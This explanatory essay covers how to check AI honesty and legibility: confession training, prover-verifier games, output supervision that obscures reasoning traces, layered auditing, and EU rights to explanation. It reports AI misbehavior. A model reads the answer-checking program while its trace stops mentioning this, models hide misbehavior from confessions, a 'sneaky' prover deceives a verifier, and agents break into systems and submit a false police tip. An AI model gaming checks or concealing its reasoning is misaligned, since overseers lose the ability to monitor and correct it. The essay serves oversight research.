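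Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, it failed to confess a larger share of its misbehavior. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the research, gives more detail for five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it missed about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9/42.1). In another 11% of cases it confessed to a hallucination it had not produced, which is about a fifth of its answers without hallucinations. The 7% and one-fifth figures are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95%. Results also varied between tests, and in one of the twelve the model admitted less than half of its misbehavior.

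According to OpenAI, almost all the missed faults came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognized its mistake. This lessens the concern about deception, but the hospital also needs to catch mistakes the model doesn't recognize. If the assistant learned the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller in training, it will probably report no problem in its confession.

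A confession is also weak evidence of what caused an answer. The scorer gets only the question, the answer and the confession, so it can't verify a statement such as "I relied on passage 2". Barak and colleagues found that on tests of whether a hint had influenced the answer, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace, although the confession helped on some tests. They add that a confession covers only what the model is asked about, so it can miss problems that a trace might reveal. However, confessions still worked when the model answered without a trace, so they may remain useful if traces become less informative.

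*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that honesty is probably the easier option for today's models but may not remain so. Checking a model's false claim that its answer is fine can be as hard as checking the answer itself, so a model that could predict which denials would pass might earn as much reward by lying as by being honest. The weak-judge experiment doesn't settle this, because anyone can count the words in a sentence once the model has pointed to it. A harder test would use faults that the scorer couldn't confirm even with help.

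Training a model to report its own misbehavior might also change its answers if the same weights do both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is switched off while the model answers, so training it can't affect the main answer.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

When Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions from before the training. The researchers, then at OpenAI, tried to prevent this by training the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round of training went as follows:

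1. The verifier studied solutions with known right or wrong answers and learned to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover received other problems, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong ones that the verifier scored highly.
3. The researchers added the new solutions, including the successful deceptions, to the verifier's training data. The next round started again with fresh copies of both models.

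The most effective reward compared each solution with others the prover had written for the same problem in the same role. Suppose four solutions in the helpful role have verifier scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, with an average of 1. The two below average each get a reward of −1, whether or not they are correct. If the top solution is correct, it gets +2, its distance above the average. If the second is wrong, it gets −1. In the sneaky role, the top two rewards have the opposite signs, so the correct solution gets −2 and the wrong one gets +1.

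Ideally, the result is complete, meaning that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and sound, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the idea to a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, and soundness must hold against every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues could test only a few kinds of attack, which they acknowledge were far from exhaustive.

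Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. But a model trained only for correctness was even more accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 80%, compared with 60% for the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

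The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The method worked when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal compute, the prover's output was accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

Kim and Lee avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learned only to get the right answer, and the translator learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of school mathematics problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's was right on 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work, because the single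 model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee suggest may also have lowered its score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translations kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it measures only whether the answers match. The translated steps may be unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues likewise describe legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

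That would be enough for some medical questions. If the assistant calculates a child's dose by weight, a pharmacist can check a clear calculation line by line, wherever the number came from. The warfarin answer has no calculation to check, so it needs a source. The training also requires problems with known answers, and the experiments covered only school mathematics.

### Leaving the raw trace alone

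Kirchner and colleagues proposed a translator, partly because training a model to make its reasoning trace look good may teach it to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers can reward the explanation users see without applying that reward to the raw trace, and confessions follow the same principle.

The separation is harder to achieve than it looks. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalized only the outputs of small Qwen models, but the traces changed too. In one task, the model could reliably find the answer only by reading the program that checked answers, and it was penalized when its output mentioned that program. After training, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its trace mentioned reading the program less often.

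Drori and colleagues identify two causes. First, the same weights produce the trace and the output, so a behavior learned for one can spread to the other. Second, the output depends on the trace, so a harmless-looking trace makes a harmless-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both.

They tested a remedy for each. Using separate models to write the trace and the output stops habits from spreading through shared weights. Excluding the output penalty from the calculation that adjusts the trace removes the other pressure. In two of three tasks, the remedies together restored most or all of the missing information with little or no loss of reward. In the third, which used hints, combining them brought the reward close to zero, and each remedy alone also lowered it. The traces lost only reasoning that the model didn't need to write down, so the results are compatible with the argument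 that necessary reasoning stays visible.

The policy therefore has drawbacks, which may include having to run a second model and losing some performance. It also requires careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward calculation. The same error affected two other Claude models, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time.

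Leaving traces unpolished also disadvantages users, because it gives a company a reason not to publish them. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that users tend to see only a sanitized summary, and that outside auditors' ability to evaluate a model after its release depends on whether the rest is hidden.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose the assistant's self-reports miss 30% of its faults and a separate auditor misses 20%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. But if the assistant reports none of the faults the auditor misses, together they miss 20%, and the hospital would catch just as many with the auditor alone.

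Real systems probably fall somewhere between. If a and b are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the errors, then:

share missed by both = ab + φ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If the correlation were 0.39, as Kohli measured between language-model judges, both checks would miss about 13% of faults, more than twice the figure for independent errors. Nobody has established that self-reports and auditors are correlated to the same degree, so the hospital would have to measure the overlap. It could plant faults in a set of answers, run both checks, and count how many of the unreported faults the auditor also misses. A share of 20% would mean the checks are independent, while 67% would mean the self-reports add nothing.

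The kind of fault matters as much as average performance when choosing between a model's confession and an outside checker. A confession may reveal a deliberate shortcut that an auditor would struggle to find in a polished answer. It won't reveal a false fact that the model learned as true, so a checker that consults a medical source is more useful for those errors.

A second layer also adds false alarms. If self-reports wrongly flag 20% of good answers, the auditor wrongly flags 5%, and their errors are independent, 24% of good answers would go to the pharmacist (1 − 0.80 × 0.95). Sending only the answers that both flag would cut that to 1%, but would miss 44% of faults (1 − 0.70 × 0.80), because a fault that either one missed would get through.

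### Who has to be convinced

Citations that a separate system has verified and repaired are best for the carer who wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, because the carer can read the supporting passage and doesn't need to know how the assistant used it. For a calculation, a solution written for a weaker checker to verify serves the same purpose.

Confessions and raw traces are useful to a developer looking for the cause of a fault, even though they are unreliable, because the developer can check a lead by changing the input and running the model again. A false lead wastes some time. A polished explanation is less useful, since training may have removed the awkward detail that would have identified the problem.

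A person contesting a decision has less power to investigate and more reason to doubt the company's account. European law has begun to define what such a person can demand. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken EU data protection law by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

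The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on February 27, 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied in practice but can keep the algorithm secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

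A sensible justification written afterwards doesn't meet the "applied in practice" standard if the system decided on other grounds, so the explanation has to be faithful as well as clear.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it as covering decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, even when a person makes the final decision. The organization that uses the system must give the explanation, and the supplier must provide the information needed for it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that rate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article probably doesn't cover the carer's question about ibuprofen, because nobody is making a decision about the carer.

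Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the law that revised the timetable, explains that provisions the law did not postpone kept that date. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new application date for Annex III high-risk systems, and the right in Article 86 covers only those systems. On a literal reading, Article 86 may already apply, but a company could argue that it has no effect until December 2027. Until then, someone refused credit by an automated system has a stronger claim under data protection law.

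None of the three designs meets these legal demands alone. A repaired citation can support a fact in the decision but doesn't explain how the system weighed it. A confession comes from the system whose decision is in dispute, and a checkable solution may not reflect how the system decided. For a credit score based on a table of figures, the simplest answer may be a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends. A bank that uses a language model could give its reasons in plain words and have an independent auditor test them by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the decision. If the bank names low income as the reason, but the decision changes when the auditor alters the postcode and not when the auditor raises the income, the applicant has grounds for a challenge.

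In *Suspicious Minds*, published by Lawfare in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) extend the concern to AI agents that act on their own. They argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize it. Their examples from 2026 include OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's agents submitting a false tip to a real police department. Someone harmed in this way would need evidence of what the agent did and why, and the developer would hold most of it.

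The EU Court's approach to trade secrets suggests a way to handle that evidence. The injured person could receive a clear explanation, while a court or regulator examined the raw trace and the records of the agent's actions in private. This would work only if the developer had kept the traces, along with the inputs and the exact version of the model that an auditor would need to rerun the decision.
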